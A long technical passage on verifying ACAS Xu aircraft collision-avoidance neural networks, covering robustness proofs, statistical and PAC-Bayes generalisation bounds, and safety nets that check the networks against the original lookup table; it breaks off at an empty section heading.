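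A test is more informative when its states and distances have a meaning in flight. The MathWorks example *Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* starts with an intruder 15,000 ft away, directly to the left and level with the ownship. The ownship flies at 955 ft/s and the intruder at 1,050 ft/s, on headings that lead to a collision in 34 seconds if neither aircraft turns. The network advises weak right. The example then varies only the two speeds:

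- **±3%:** the verifier proves that the advisory stays weak right.
- **±8%:** the first bounds are too loose to decide, but after splitting the range of intruder speeds in two, the verifier proves the same result.
- **±25%:** a search finds a state in which the network gives clear of conflict.

In the ±25% case, the ownship flies at 1,064 ft/s and the intruder at 765 ft/s. MathWorks considers the change of advisory sensible because the slower intruder is no longer a threat. The geometry supports this, since the aircraft would pass about 11,300 ft apart without turning. The network is not robust here by the formal definition, even though the new advisory is correct. The proof for ±3% shows that the advisory stays the same within those limits, but the danger may still vary, from a collision to a miss of 2,000 ft if the ownship flies straight on.

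### From points to regions

*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) uses data to find regions where the advisory ought to be constant. The method starts from inputs with known advisories and splits them into clusters of nearby points until each cluster has a single advisory. It then shrinks each cluster to a ball whose radius is the average distance of its points from the centre, because the edge of a cluster may lie close to a decision boundary. A verifier then checks the network inside the ball, one wrong advisory at a time. Even if the network is not robust there, the check may still show that it never gives a particular wrong advisory, such as strong left. The researchers call this targeted robustness.

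The method grouped 2,662,704 labelled inputs for one ACAS Xu network into 7,246 clusters, 146 of which held a single input. The Reluplex program then ran for up to 12 hours on each of the 40 densest clusters. It proved 18 of them safe against every wrong advisory and nine safe against some. It found counterexamples in six clusters.

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, report a larger total of 177 proved regions for the same set of inputs. Of these, 125 are safe against every wrong advisory and 52 against particular ones. In one region, the network always gives "clear of conflict". The region's radius is 0.28 in Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the sizes of the changes in all five inputs. The range may vary by 17,000 ft if nothing else changes. If all five inputs change equally, each may vary by only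 0.056, which is 3,400 ft for range.

The proved regions are smaller than the clusters suggest. DeepSafe formed its ACAS Xu clusters with straight-line distance, but Reluplex can't handle that measure, so the proofs use Manhattan distance with the same radius. In two dimensions, this replaces a circle with the diamond inside it. In five dimensions, the corresponding shape fills only about 5% of the ball, so the proofs are valid but leave most of each cluster unchecked. Choosing the densest clusters also favours regions where the network had plenty of data and was likely to do well.

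In their study of the ACAS sXu prototype, Irfan and colleagues took their regions from the lookup table and sampled them at random, so their results describe the networks more broadly. For each of 45 networks, they grouped neighbouring table points with the same advisory, then divided each group into boxes that contain no point with a different advisory. A typical network had about 71,000 boxes. They drew 36,375 boxes from across all the networks, about 1% of the total, and used the verifier Marabou to check whether the network gives the table's advisory everywhere inside each one.

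If Marabou found a counterexample, the program cut the box into four parts and checked each one. It stopped cutting a part once it had shrunk to 5% of the full range in every input, and counted all of that part as not robust. The robust share is the fraction of the box's volume that remains. This slightly understates the true share, because a small part counts as a failure even if only one corner of it is wrong.

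| Robust share of volume | Result |
|---|---|
| Median network | 99.66% |
| Mean of the 45 networks | 97.68% |
| Networks above 95% | 41 |
| Networks between 80% and 95% | 3 |
| Worst network | 67.03% |

Every network had counterexamples. The test is stricter than local robustness in one respect, because it compares the network's output with the table's advisory rather than the network's own. A network that gave the same wrong advisory throughout a box would be robust by the usual definition but score zero on this test.

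### What the boxes leave out

These shares cover only the insides of the boxes. Each box ends at its outermost table points, so the gap between neighbouring points with different advisories belongs to no box. Irfan and colleagues intended this, since the decision boundary runs through that gap and nobody should expect a constant advisory there. But the method also leaves out gaps between boxes with the same advisory. They left a second pass to recover these gaps for future work, and they do not report how much of the domain the boxes cover.

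The missing part is probably large. The full table has 121 million states for 50 networks, or 2.4 million each, an average of about 32 points per box. To have any width in all five inputs, a box needs at least two points along each, or 2⁵ = 32 in total. A few very large boxes probably raise the average, so many of the others must be flat in at least one input, for example by covering only a single ownship speed.

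The change of coordinates leaves out a little more of each box. The table gives the intruder's position as a range and a bearing, but these networks take rectangular coordinates, so the researchers replaced the curved edges of each box with straight lines. On a box that spans 90° of bearing, the straight outer edge cuts off up to 29% of the maximum range.

The regions near boundaries are also where the networks follow the table least well. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) compares ACAS Xu networks with the table state by state. The networks matched the table in only about 57 to 70% of states that require a manoeuvre, and did markedly better where the table's advisory is clear of conflict. The paper attributes the gap to narrow, complicated regions where a small change of state changes the advisory. A result stated as a share of the domain's volume gives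 these regions little weight, because most of the domain consists of distant or diverging aircraft.

MathWorks' example on global stability leaves no regions out, because it divides the whole domain of one ACAS Xu network into 248,832 boxes, with 12 slices per input. Each box spans about 5,060 ft of range and 30° of bearing. The network is the one used for level aircraft when the previous advisory was clear of conflict. The verifier proved that the advisory is constant in 35.5% of the boxes. That advisory was clear of conflict in every case, so the verifier proved no boxes in which the network recommends a turn.

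The verifier neither proved nor disproved robustness for the other 64.5% of boxes. Some contain a decision boundary, and in others the bounds were too loose for boxes of that size. With each input divided into only eight slices, the verifier had proved 18% of boxes robust, so finer boxes help. MathWorks also bounded how much the scores can change within a box, but that bound, about 206,000, is far too loose to be useful.

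A further example, *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Network Using Adaptive Mesh*, subdivides only the undecided boxes. It fixes the range at 15,000 ft and both speeds at their values in the earlier example, and lets the bearing and relative heading take any value. After subdividing down to about half a degree, the verifier had proved that the advisory is constant within each box over 99.0% of this plane. The remaining 1% contains the decision boundaries. This is close to the best possible result for a network with several advisories, but it covers only one range and one pair of speeds.

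The map of that plane also shows a small, enclosed patch of strong right between regions of weak right and clear of conflict. MathWorks warns that the network may not be trustworthy there and suggests further analysis or retraining. The advisory is constant inside the patch, so a local robustness test would pass at any state far enough from the edge. The fault, if it is one, would appear only on a map of the surroundings or in a comparison with the table.

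### Violations that are not errors

A violation can be harmless. Suppose the table has points at ranges of 10,000 and 11,000 ft, and gives weak right at the first and clear of conflict at the second. The true boundary could lie anywhere between them. If the network changes its advisory at 11,100 ft, it advises weak right in the first 100 ft of the box for clear of conflict, which begins at 11,000 ft. A verifier correctly reports a violation, but at a closing speed of 1,200 ft/s, the network starts a gentle turn less than a tenth of a second early.

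Such a shifted boundary usually does little harm, because the two advisories have nearly equal scores where they meet. An enclosed patch, or a turn in the wrong direction far from any boundary, is more worrying. Counting violations or measuring robust volume does not distinguish between these cases.

Gopinath and colleagues asked the developers of the ACAS Xu networks about the counterexamples from DeepSafe. The developers advised them to look for states with the same relative heading and both speeds as nearby, correctly labelled inputs. Under this restriction, two of the six clusters had no counterexamples. The developers accepted the examples in the other four as valid, but described them as small-range or border cases of little interest. That judgement deserves caution because the wrong advisories included strong left in place of strong right, and the developers assessed a few states without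 following the encounter to its end.

A similar pattern appears in a Boeing system for landing at airports without a control tower. Its network estimates the probability of a collision with another vehicle and rejects the landing if the estimate exceeds 0.75. In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues tested the network around 100 simulated states that it had classified correctly. All 50 safe states were robust to every size of input change they tried. Of the 50 collision states, 48 were robust to the smallest change and 45 to the largest. They suggest that a large enough change turns some collisions into safe encounters, so the network is right to change its answer. When they varied one input at a time, changing the intruder's speed caused the most failures, which they explain in the same way, since a slow intruder may never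 reach the aircraft.

In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (October 2025), Afzal, Gupta and colleagues examined counterexamples that the verifier α,β-CROWN found for image classifiers. They call a counterexample a false positive if an expert would accept the network's new answer, as when a distorted 0 looks like a 6. In place of an expert, they used a panel of other networks and accepted any label chosen by at least about 30% of the panel. By this standard, 6.9% of the counterexamples were false positives for one network that classifies handwritten digits, and 1.95% were for one that classifies small photographs.

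The researchers then checked the panel's decisions by hand, and the shares of false positives rose. They counted 79 among the 695 counterexamples for the digits, which is 11.4%, although the paper gives 12.86%. The share for the photographs was 5.7%. When they set the verifier to accept any label that the panel considered plausible for the original image, the share for the digits fell to 3.2%.

Most violations in that study were therefore real errors, but the same may not be true for aircraft. A picture of a digit rarely looks halfway between a 0 and a 6, whereas range, bearing and speed vary continuously, and every turning region has an edge where a neighbouring advisory is almost as good. Border cases are probably more common among encounter states, but only comparing the advisories' true scores would show how common they are.

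*Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) proposes another remedy, a definition of robustness that tolerates confusion between related classes. For collision avoidance, a designer might accept a change from weak right to strong right but not from right to left. The paper tests the idea on ACAS Xu, but because the original training data are not public, it uses random inputs labelled by one of the public networks. The results therefore concern agreement with that network, not with the lookup table. The designer must also know enough about aviation to decide which confusions are harmless, whereas the main convenience of standard robustness is that it requires no such knowledge.

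### Estimating how often the advisory changes

A yes-or-no answer is of limited use when a property must fail somewhere. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, instead estimate the probability of a violation. They choose a distribution of inputs, such as the uniform distribution over the box around x₀, and define a function s(x) that is at least zero whenever the property fails. For the ACAS Xu networks, where the lowest score wins, s(x) can be the score of the original advisory minus the lowest score among the other four. Their measure of robustness is the probability that s(x) ≥ 0.

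Plain sampling works if violations are common. If one input in a million causes a violation, a million random samples still have a 37% chance of containing none. Webb and colleagues therefore use adaptive multi-level splitting, which approaches the violation in stages:

1. Draw random inputs and rank them by s(x), so that the inputs closest to a violation come first.
2. Keep the top tenth, say, and record the value of s(x) at the cut as the new level.
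3. Copy the surviving inputs to restore the original number, and move each copy at random without letting it fall below the level.
4. Repeat until the level reaches zero, and multiply the fractions kept at each stage.

If each stage keeps a tenth, six stages correspond to a probability of one in a million. The method needs only to run the network, so it works for networks too large for a verifier. If no violation exists, the stages would otherwise go on forever, so the program stops once its estimate falls below a chosen limit and reports zero.

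Any violation that a sampling-based method finds is certain, but an estimate of zero probability is only a statistical conclusion. With plain sampling, if *n* random samples contain no violation, the probability of a violation is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. More samples lower this bound but never bring it to zero. The estimate also depends on the chosen distribution. A uniform distribution over a box of inputs gives the same weight to common encounters as to ones that no aircraft will ever meet, so the result isn't the probability of a wrong advisory in flight.

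Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, compute guaranteed bounds on the probability that the advisory changes. Their program divides the inputs into boxes and uses an ordinary verifier's bounds on each. Suppose it proves that the advisory is unchanged throughout boxes that hold 97% of the probability and changed throughout boxes that hold 1%. The probability of a change then lies between 1% and 3%, and splitting the undecided boxes narrows the interval. On an existing set of ACAS Xu robustness problems, the program took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier method that also gives guaranteed answers.

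Such bounds still take a lot of computation for some questions. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates them for a functional rule that forbids the advisory "clear of conflict". Its method left less probability undecided than the tool ProbStar in a similar time, while a branch-and-bound method timed out on every ACAS Xu problem in the comparison. To finish, the methods stop refining regions below a cut-off of 0.00001, so a gap always remains between the guaranteed lower and upper bounds.

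## What generalisation promises about encounters outside the training data

Unlike a proved rule, generalisation describes an average over new encounter states, so it depends on how likely each state is to occur.

### Expected error and the generalisation gap

Write D for the distribution of encounter states in use, meaning the probability with which each state comes up. A loss measures how wrong the network's output is in one state. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong advisory and 0 for a right one. Three quantities follow:

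- The expected error R is the average loss over states drawn from D. With the simplest loss, it is the probability that the advisory is wrong in a random state.
- The training error R_train is the average loss over the *n* training states.
- The generalisation gap is the difference, R − R_train.

A designer can calculate the training error R_train exactly but not the expected error R, which includes states that nobody has tried. A generalisation bound guarantees that R − R_train ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of training data.

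A network can have a small generalisation gap and still have a large error. A network that advises "clear of conflict" in every state is wrong about as often on new states as on training states, so it has almost no gap. A useful guarantee needs either a low training error together with a small gap, or a direct bound on the expected error.

### A bound from held-out encounters

The most direct bound comes from a test on fresh data, and it is the 3/*n* limit mentioned earlier for random samples. Suppose a tester waits until training is over, draws *n* encounter states independently from D, and finds no wrong advisory. If *p* is the unknown probability of a wrong advisory, the chance of *n* correct advisories in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as *p* grows. It reaches 5% when

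(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

For one million test encounters, with one state drawn from each, *p* is about 3 in a million. A higher true error rate would produce at least one error in the test with a probability above 95%, so a test without errors supports, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 3 in a million. The confidence level describes the test procedure. Among many networks with an error rate of exactly 3 in a million, about one in twenty would pass without an error. For 99.9% confidence, ln(1,000) replaces ln(20), and the bound rises to 6.9 in a million.

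If the test does find errors, Hoeffding's inequality gives a similar bound:

R ≤ R_test + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With a million states and 95% confidence, the added term is 0.0012. A network that is wrong in 5.6% of the test states is therefore wrong in at most 5.72% of states drawn from D. Neither formula depends on the network's size or training.

Both formulas require independent samples. States from successive seconds of one encounter are closely related, so a million states from 20,000 simulated encounters of 50 seconds each are not a million independent samples. The tester can instead count each encounter as one sample. If none of the 20,000 contains a wrong advisory, the probability that a new encounter contains one is at most 1.5 in 10,000.

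The developer must also not use the test data to choose the network. If a developer tests 100 networks and keeps one that made no errors, the bound has to hold for all 100 at once. Dividing the permitted 5% chance that the bound fails equally among them gives a bound of ln(100/0.05)/n, or 7.6 in a million when n is one million.

The hardest condition to meet is that the test states come from the same distribution as the states met in use. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) names this dependence on sampling as the main drawback of statistical verification. It proposes that regulators set a permitted failure probability and that developers demonstrate it with a method called RoMA. RoMA changes an input at random many times, records the highest score of any wrong answer each time, fits a normal curve to these scores, and uses the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would score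 highest. On ACAS Xu networks, its estimates came within 1% of exact counts and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. That comparison covers only local robustness, and an error of even a tenth of a percentage point would be far larger than a failure rate of 3 in a million. Unlike RoMA, the 3/*n* bound doesn't assume that the scores follow a particular distribution.

Levy and Perl also cite the aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours for functions such as flight control. Showing by testing alone, at 95% confidence, that a system meets this limit would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Simulation can supply very large numbers of encounters, but the bound on the failure rate then applies to the simulator's distribution of encounters.

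Even a valid bound on the overall error rate does not show which states the errors occur in. Suppose one state in 10,000 requires a strong turn. A million test states would then include about 100 of these, and if the network gives the correct advisory in all 100, the tester can conclude only that its error rate in such states is below about 3%. Sampling the dangerous states separately solves this problem if the tester knows which states they are.

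The simplest loss also weights all errors equally, so advising "clear of conflict" five seconds before a collision counts the same as starting a weak turn a tenth of a second early. Because one encounter involves many decisions, an error rate per state does not translate directly into a rate of near mid-air collisions (NMACs).

### Why bounds from the training data are loose

With a bound calculated from the training data, the designer would not need to hold any data back. But those data have already been used to select the network, which raises the same problem as the 100 candidates, with far more candidates.

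An ACAS Xu prototype network has 13,305 weights and constants. If each is stored as a 32-bit number, there are 2^425,760 possible networks, a count whose natural logarithm is about 295,000. Gopinath and colleagues used 2,662,704 labelled states, which matches one network's share of the lookup table. If these were independent samples and the trained network made no errors on them, its expected error would be at most 295,000/2,662,704, or 11%. If it made some errors, the Hoeffding version of the bound would allow its expected error to exceed its training error by up to 24 percentage points. The bound is this loose because it holds for every network of that architecture at once, including those that fit the training states perfectly and fail everywhere else.

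More refined bounds replace the count of networks with another measure of complexity. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) is the final report of MLEAP, a project that Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). It gives the general form:

gap ≤ √((complexity + ln(1/δ))/n)

In Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) theory, the complexity is the largest number of inputs that the class of networks can label in every possible way. For a ReLU network, this grows roughly with the number of layers times the number of weights. Seven layers and 13,305 weights give about 93,000, and the bound comes to 0.19. This estimate leaves out constants and a logarithmic factor of about ten, and including the logarithmic factor would raise the bound to about 0.6. The bound would then guarantee only that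 the error rate on new states is at most 60 percentage points higher than in training, which is of little use.

PAC-Bayes bounds depend on how much the network learned. Before training, the designer chooses a probability distribution over possible networks, called the prior. After training, a second distribution, the posterior, concentrates on networks close to the trained one. The complexity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which measures the information that training added. In a common version,

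gap ≤ √((KL + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)).

With 2.66 million states, the bound guarantees a gap of at most one percentage point only if the divergence stays below about 750 bits. The stored network takes up 425,760 bits. The bound is therefore this tight only if almost all of the weights' precision is irrelevant, for example because random changes to the weights hardly affect the scores. The same idea underlies compression bounds, which replace the network with a simpler one that behaves almost identically.

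Progress on larger networks has been limited. EASA's report describes a 2017 result that optimised a PAC-Bayes bound for a two-layer network with random weights, and later work that extends such bounds to fixed weights. It also cites a comparison of more than 40 complexity measures on over 10,000 image networks, in which some failed badly at predicting generalisation. Large networks often have more weights than training examples and can fit even random labels, so a bound that covers everything they could have learned cannot be small.

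### The MLEAP results for ACAS Xu

The ACAS Xu networks are a favourable case because each has about 200 training states for every weight. The MLEAP consortium calculated several bounds for them and for two larger aviation networks. The table shows the post-training values of the four bounds the consortium applied to all three systems.

| Bound (number in EASA's report) | ACAS Xu, 13,000 weights per network | Dent detection in photographs, 7 million weights | Air traffic control speech, 310 million weights |
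|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 4,642 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 52 | 2,255 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 15 | 90 |
| 6 | 0.008 | 468 | 16,425 |

If the loss runs from 0 to 1, no gap can exceed 1, so the values for the two larger networks are uninformative. For ACAS Xu, the consortium concludes that the average prediction error over the full domain is below a few per cent. These bounds are tight by the standards of the field, but 0.008 is more than 2,500 times the bound of 3 in a million that an error-free test on a million states would give.

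The ACAS Xu values may also be somewhat too low. The report gives more than 13 million training inputs per network, but that figure appears to count scores, since 2.66 million states with five scores each make 13.3 million. Five scores from one state are not independent samples, and counting states instead would increase a bound of the general form above by a factor of about 2.2.

A more basic problem is that the bounds assume random samples from the distribution of states encountered in use, whereas the table is a regular grid. No bound is needed at the grid points, because running the network on all 2.66 million of them gives the exact error. A bound would be useful for states between the grid points, but the assumption fails there.

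The consortium also retrained one network, the one for level aircraft and a previous advisory of clear of conflict. Most states in the table call for clear of conflict, so a network can reach a low average error while handling turns badly. The consortium tried two remedies:

- **Weighted loss:** states with clear of conflict count for less in training.
- **Added data:** where two neighbouring grid points share a turning advisory, a new point between them receives the same advisory. If the table gives weak left for intruder speeds of 200 and 201 ft/s, for example, the training data gain a point at 200.5 ft/s with weak left.

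Neither remedy had a clear effect on generalisation. Of nine bounds for the retrained network, five were above 1. Eight had the same value in all three versions of the network, and the other rose from 2.2 to 2.5 with the weighted loss and to 5.2 with the added data. The eight unchanged bounds mainly reflect the architecture and the amount of data, so they cannot show which version is best. The account of this experiment gives no split between training and test states and no test error, so the bounds cannot be compared with a measured gap.

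A bound on the scores also guarantees little about the advisories. The consortium points out that the best two scores may differ by only 1%. Errors of slightly more than half a per cent in opposite directions would then reverse their order. A map of one network's advisories shows a possible example. For two drones flying in opposite directions at 430 ft/s, the network recommends a sharp turn when the intruder is far away on the right, whereas the table gives weak left. The consortium left the cause for further analysis.

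The project's robustness chapter adds little about new inputs. The consortium checked the ten *Reluplex* properties with the verifier nnenum and found counterexamples only to properties 2, 7 and 8. It could not test how sensitive the networks are to changes in the training data, because the original training was not available. It also ran no separate tests of rare or extreme states, reasoning that a proof over the whole domain would include them, but checking the ten properties does not provide such a proof.

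### Three kinds of new input

States in flight can fall between the training grid points, lie outside the trained ranges, or occur with different frequencies than in training.

The gaps between grid points can be wide. According to Christensen and colleagues, the HorizontalCAS table has 41 values each for bearing and relative heading. If evenly spaced, these values are 9° apart, and the true bearing may differ from the nearest grid value by up to 4.5°. At a range of 10,000 ft, a 4.5° difference is about 780 ft to the side. The network fills these gaps with a continuous function, which is most likely to be wrong near decision boundaries.

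Testing the network between the table's grid points requires correct answers that the table doesn't contain. A designer could solve the decision problem again on a finer grid, or withhold some grid points from training and test on those. The MLEAP consortium suggests interpolating new points close to decision boundaries and checking whether the network's advisories lead to unsafe situations. Simulation provides indirect evidence, because simulated aircraft also pass through states between grid points. The 45 small networks of 2018 matched the table's NMAC rate in simulation, so their errors between grid points did no measurable harm on average.

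No training data constrain the network outside the trained ranges. Far enough outside those ranges, a ReLU network's scores change linearly and can grow without limit, so any advisory may score best. A simple check on the inputs can catch many such states. For example, the prototype gives clear of conflict beyond 60,760 ft without running a network. But the check works only for quantities that the system monitors. HorizontalCAS has no speed inputs and assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 ft/s, so it would give the same advisory for an intruder at 600 ft/s as for one at 200 ft/s. The ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots, or about 1,010 ft/s.

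Setting separate limits on each input can also make the operational design domain too broad. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, distinguish the ranges of single parameters from the relations between them, such as the way a car's smallest turning radius depends on its speed. A state can lie within every range and still be a combination missing from the data. Their method builds the domain from recorded states, each of which contributes a value that is highest at that state and fades with distance. A new state belongs to the domain if the combined value there exceeds a threshold. The method helps most with recorded data, whereas the ACAS Xu table already contains every combination of its grid values, including many that aircraft will rarely or never meet.

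States in flight can also lie within the trained ranges but occur with different frequencies than in training. Training on the table weights each grid point equally, whereas the frequencies in flight depend on the airspace and the traffic. Suppose a network is wrong in 1% of the states that call for clear of conflict and 35% of those that call for a turn. If turning states make up 5% of the test, its error rate is 2.7%. If they make up half of the states in real conflicts, its error rate there is 18%.

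A designer can allow for a limited shift in how often each state occurs. If no state is more than 1,000 times as likely in use as in the test, the error rate in use is at most 1,000 times the rate in the test. A bound of 3 in a million then becomes 3 in 1,000. A verifier's proof that a rule holds for every input in a region does not depend on how often each input occurs, so it remains valid after such a shift.

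The best advisory can also change when the encounter state does not. If intruders turn more sharply than the table's designers assumed, the table's advisory for a given state may no longer be the best one. Even a network that reproduced the table perfectly would then give the wrong advisory.

### Choosing networks by how far they disagree

Where the correct answers for new inputs are unknown, a designer can compare several networks with one another. Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, start from the hypothesis that good networks make similar decisions while bad ones go wrong in different ways. Their method has four steps:

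1. Train several networks on the same task with different random seeds, and keep those that perform well under the training conditions.
2. For each pair, find the largest distance between their outputs anywhere in the new input domain.
3. Average these distances for each network to get its disagreement score.
4. Remove the quarter of the networks with the highest scores, recalculate the scores among the rest, and repeat until the scores are nearly equal.

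A verifier does the second step as a binary search. Each round checks whether any input makes the two outputs differ by at least α. If one does, the search continues with a larger α, and otherwise with a smaller one. Ten rounds narrow an interval of width 1 to about 0.001. Sixteen networks form 120 pairs, and each pair needs its own search.

In one experiment, 16 networks had learned to balance a pole on a cart that moved along a platform extending 2.4 units either side of the centre. The new domain allowed positions up to 10 units away. Only five networks performed well on a longer, shifted platform. The method kept three networks, all among those five. In another experiment, 16 networks controlled how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Nine failed when the connection could lose far more data than in training, and the method removed all nine. Amir and colleagues report similar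 success on a third task, driving a car out of a valley. When they replaced the verifier with a gradient-based search, the search often missed the largest disagreements and in most cases selected networks that generalised poorly.

None of these experiments involves collision avoidance, and the method would need some adaptation. Two good networks will place a decision boundary in slightly different positions, so in the strip between them one network may advise "clear of conflict" and the other a turn. Almost every pair would therefore disagree completely somewhere if the method compared their advisories. Comparing their scores instead would treat a slightly shifted boundary as a small difference.

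Agreement between networks is also weaker evidence than a correct answer, because networks that learn from the same table inherit its faults and may make the same mistake outside its ranges. The method ranks networks but does not bound the error rate of the ones it keeps.

### Compression or generalisation

One objection to this analysis is that collision avoidance networks do not need to generalise. The table already contains the scores for every grid point, so training on all of it amounts to compressing a file. Christensen and colleagues take this view in their work on safety nets. They train, validate and test on the complete table, consider overfitting harmless because there are no other data to fit, and state that the generalisation gap is zero by construction. The MLEAP consortium likewise remarks that the aim here is to fit the table completely, whereas the usual aim is to perform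 well on unseen data.

When the training and test states are the same, the generalisation gap is zero because the training error and the expected error are the same average. This is little evidence that the network is accurate, since the gap would also be zero for a network that gave the wrong advisory in half of all states. A safety net removes the errors by comparing the network with the table in every state and storing a correction wherever the network is wrong.

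The main reply to the objection is that aircraft also encounter states between grid points. Christensen and colleagues deal with this by rounding each state to the nearest grid point before the system chooses an advisory. The network then receives only grid points as input, so compression is an accurate description of its task. They call the rounding a deliberate departure from the original tables, which they say interpolate between points, although the horizontal prototype described earlier also used the nearest point.

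Rounding each state to the nearest grid point avoids relying on the network between grid points, but the advisory for that point may not suit the actual state. The HorizontalCAS table has 32 values of range up to 56,000 ft, an average spacing of about 1,800 ft, so rounding can change the range by several hundred feet and each angle by up to 4.5°. Christensen and colleagues limit their guarantee to the grid and leave extending it to continuous states for future work.

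If the network receives the measured state directly, it has to generalise. Irfan and colleagues could not confirm the table's advisory in an average of 2.3% of the volume of their boxes, even though all the table points in a box share one advisory. Some of this volume probably surrounds table points that the networks also got wrong, so the figure does not measure only errors between points. It does show that a network is not guaranteed to match the table throughout a region just because all the table points there share one advisory.

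## Proving that the network agrees with the original table

The most demanding requirement on a network that replaces the lookup table is that it gives the table's advisory in every encounter state. This requirement covers the whole operational design domain, whereas the functional properties in *Reluplex* mostly cover small regions. It also needs no hand-written rules, because the table is the specification.

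A high average rate of agreement does not meet this requirement. The advisory from Julian and colleagues' single large network differed from the table's in 2.02% of states, or about 2.4 million out of 120 million. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* also showed that disagreements are more common where the table recommends a turn. Some of the disagreement in that comparison may come from a change of table, since the study's tables hold nearly 450 million states in total and the networks learned from one with 120 million.

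Researchers have looked for disagreements either by trying to prove agreement region by region or by running the network on every grid point. With both methods, they store the failures in a safety net, a small table that the system consults before the network.

### Proving agreement box by box

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proposed a safety net for the horizontal ACAS Xu. They cut the input space along the table's grid, so that each box has grid points at its corners and none inside. Write NN(l) for the set of advisories that the network gives anywhere in box *l*, and LUT(l) for the set that the table gives there. The network passes the box if

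NN(l) ⊆ LUT(l),

which means that it never gives an advisory in the box that the table does not also give there. The procedure has four steps:

1. DeepPoly, a fast but incomplete verifier, checks each box and either proves the condition or leaves the box undecided.
2. Two slower verifiers, Reluplex and Planet, examine the undecided boxes.
3. Every box without a proof goes into the safety net, together with its table entries.
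4. In flight, a check module tests whether the current state lies in a stored box. If it does, the system uses the table entry, and otherwise it runs the network.

The researchers applied the procedure to the prototype's networks and to two designs of their own. DeepPoly needed about 15 minutes for each, and the slower verifiers needed 48 to 63 hours. The difficult boxes were those where the table recommends a turn.

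These results cover only a small part of the domain. The researchers set τ to zero and fixed the ownship's speed at 438 ft/s and the intruder's at 414 ft/s, which left 304,000 boxes in range, bearing and relative heading. If both speeds varied, there would be 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many. At the same rate, the slower verifiers would need eight to eleven months for τ = 0 alone. Damour and colleagues argue that the fixed speeds are usually the worst case because slower aircraft receive similar advisories. They do not prove this, and the argument does not cover faster aircraft, although the prototype accepts speeds up to 1,200 ft/s.

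Christensen and colleagues report that the two new designs agreed with the table at rates of 95.4% and 95.8%. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing where the errors are. Beyond 10,000 ft, 95% of the table's advisories are clear of conflict, so a network that always advised clear of conflict would score 95% there. Below 5,000 ft, only 15% are clear of conflict, while 38% are strong left and 36% strong right. The networks' accuracy fell as the range decreased.

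The published sizes conflict. According to the text of the 2021 paper, the failed boxes take up 974 kB for the prototype's networks and about 4 kB for each new design. At 24 bytes per box, that is about 40,600 and 170 boxes. Christensen and colleagues quote 162 kB and 39 kB for the new designs, or about 6,750 and 1,625 boxes. By either set of figures, fewer than 3% of the boxes failed for the new designs. Christensen and colleagues also quote 122 MB for the networks of one design, which must be far too high. Each of those networks has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and takes up 53 kB, so even 45 of them need only 2.4 MB.

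### What a passed box guarantees

In 87% of the boxes, all corners have the same advisory. If the network passes the check on such a box, it gives that advisory at every point inside, including the points between grid values.

The guarantee is weaker in the other 13%, which contain the decision boundaries. If some corners of a box have weak right and the others have clear of conflict, the network may give either advisory anywhere in the box, even clear of conflict at a corner where the table has weak right. An interior grid point is a corner of eight boxes, though, so a wrong advisory there passes only if it is allowed in all eight. Errors can therefore go undetected only beside a decision boundary, where the two advisories usually have similar scores.

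If a box has both strong left and strong right at its corners, the network may switch between them any number of times inside the box and still satisfy the condition NN(l) ⊆ LUT(l). The table, however, has only a single boundary there.

### Running the network on every grid point

If a network receives only grid points as input, a computer can check it without a verifier by running it on every point. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, added a step before the network that rounds each measured state to the nearest grid point. They trained two networks on an extended version of HorizontalCAS with four values for each aircraft's speed. For one value of τ and one previous advisory, the grid has 860,672 points. Running the larger network on all of them took 0.87 seconds on one processor core, whereas the verifier ReluVal took 171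 seconds to settle property 9 alone.

Such a sweep can also avoid the mismatch between a network's formula and the program that runs on the aircraft. If the developer runs the sweep with the aircraft's own software and arithmetic, the outputs include every rounding error.

Jia and Rinard's two networks agreed with their table in 96.87% and 98.54% of states. Christensen and colleagues also store the table's advisory for every error the sweep finds, and did this for all the HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS networks. The number of corrections below follows from the coverage. One MiB is about 1.05 MB.

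| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections stored | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system gives the table's advisory at every grid point, however poor the network is. A worse network only makes the safety net larger. The researchers therefore searched for the design with the smallest total size, counting both the network and the safety net. They trained each network five times and kept the best result. Three to five hidden layers with 50 to 100 neurons each worked best.

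### How much memory the safety net saves

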